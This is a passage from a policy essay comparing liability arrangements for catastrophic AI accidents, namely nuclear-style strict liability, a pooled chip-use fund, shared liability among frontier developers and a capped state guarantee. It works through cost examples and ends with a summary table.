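Nuclear power has the most developed rules for accidents that a single company can't pay for. Under the main nuclear liability treaties, the operator of the plant is liable without proof of fault, and victims don't have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. The operator must have insurance, and its liability can be capped. If the insurance falls short, the state pays the rest, up to the cap. ITLOS noted in 2011 that treaties on nuclear energy and oil pollution combine strict liability with limits on liability.

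Making one company liable would help greatly in AI, where the developer, the cloud company and the user could otherwise blame each other for years. But it would be better to cap only what the state pays, because a cap on the developer's own liability would weaken its incentive to prevent harm. If the developer in the example could pay $50 billion but owed at most $20 billion, its expected payment would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.2 billion.

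A pooled fund can pay even when nobody knows who caused the harm. After large oil spills from tankers, an international fund collects money from companies that receive oil by sea. An AI fund could charge for the use of advanced chips. At 10 cents per chip per hour, a million chips running constantly would bring in about $880 million a year, so the fund would take more than eleven years to reach $10 billion. It would suit medium-sized accidents and harm from untraceable copies of AI models, but it would do little to make developers careful, because a safe developer and a reckless one with the same number of chips would pay the same.

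Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay in full, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest, with larger shares for riskier companies. He bases the idea on the American associations through which insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor. American nuclear operators have a similar arrangement. Each plant site carries $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion.

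Suppose the five American developers have the same figures as in the example and share liability equally. After a $500 billion accident they could together pay $250 billion, half of the loss. Each developer would face an expected cost of $2.5 billion a year, but only $0.5 billion of that would come from its own mistakes. The $1 billion safety measure would still save the developer that bought it just $0.25 billion, but it would save each of the other four the same amount. The total saving of $1.25 billion would exceed the measure's cost, so competitors would have a reason to demand it or help pay for it, which is the mutual monitoring that Friedman hopes for. His risk-based shares would add a direct reward, since a safer company would pay less when a competitor failed.

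Competitors in a pool would need to inspect each other's work to judge the risk, and they guard that work closely. A $250 billion payment would also bankrupt all five at once, and the US government would probably step in before that happened. A single pool for American and Chinese developers is even less likely, because each government would be asking its companies to pay for accidents caused by the other country's developers and open their records to rivals.

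| Version | Who pays | Victim must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space rule | The state, without limit | Damage and its source | The United States would probably refuse |
| Seabed rule | The developer, and the state if its own failure caused the damage | For the state's share, that failure and its effect | Victims may get little |
| Capped state guarantee | The developer, then the state up to a limit | Damage and its source | The largest losses stay uncovered |
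| Pooled fund | All users of advanced chips | Damage by some AI model | Little reward for safety |
| Shared liability | The developer, then its competitors | Damage and its source | One accident could ruin the whole industry |

A capped state guarantee seems the easiest form of state liability to negotiate. The licence would make the developer strictly liable, without a cap, for harm done while it controls the model, and would require it to carry insurance. The licensing state would cover what the developer could not pay, up to a fixed amount. It would owe more only if its own lack of diligence had caused the damage.

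Both home states already accept something similar for nuclear power. A Chinese directive of 2007 limited an operator's liability to 300 million yuan and promised up to 800 million yuan of state money beyond that. The United States has joined a 1997 convention under which governments contribute to compensation after a serious nuclear accident in another member state, and US law provides for recovering the American share from nuclear suppliers. A finance ministry can plan for a promise with a known limit, and two rivals can more easily agree on equal promises if both are capped.

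The size of the guarantee would matter as much as its existence. If the state guaranteed $100 billion in the example, victims of the $500 billion accident would receive $150 billion. The $1 billion safety measure would then save the state and the developer a combined $0.75 billion a year, so neither a fee nor self-interest would give the developer enough reason to adopt it. The guarantee would have to exceed $150 billion before the measure saved them more than it cost. With any smaller guarantee, the treaty would have to require the measure directly.
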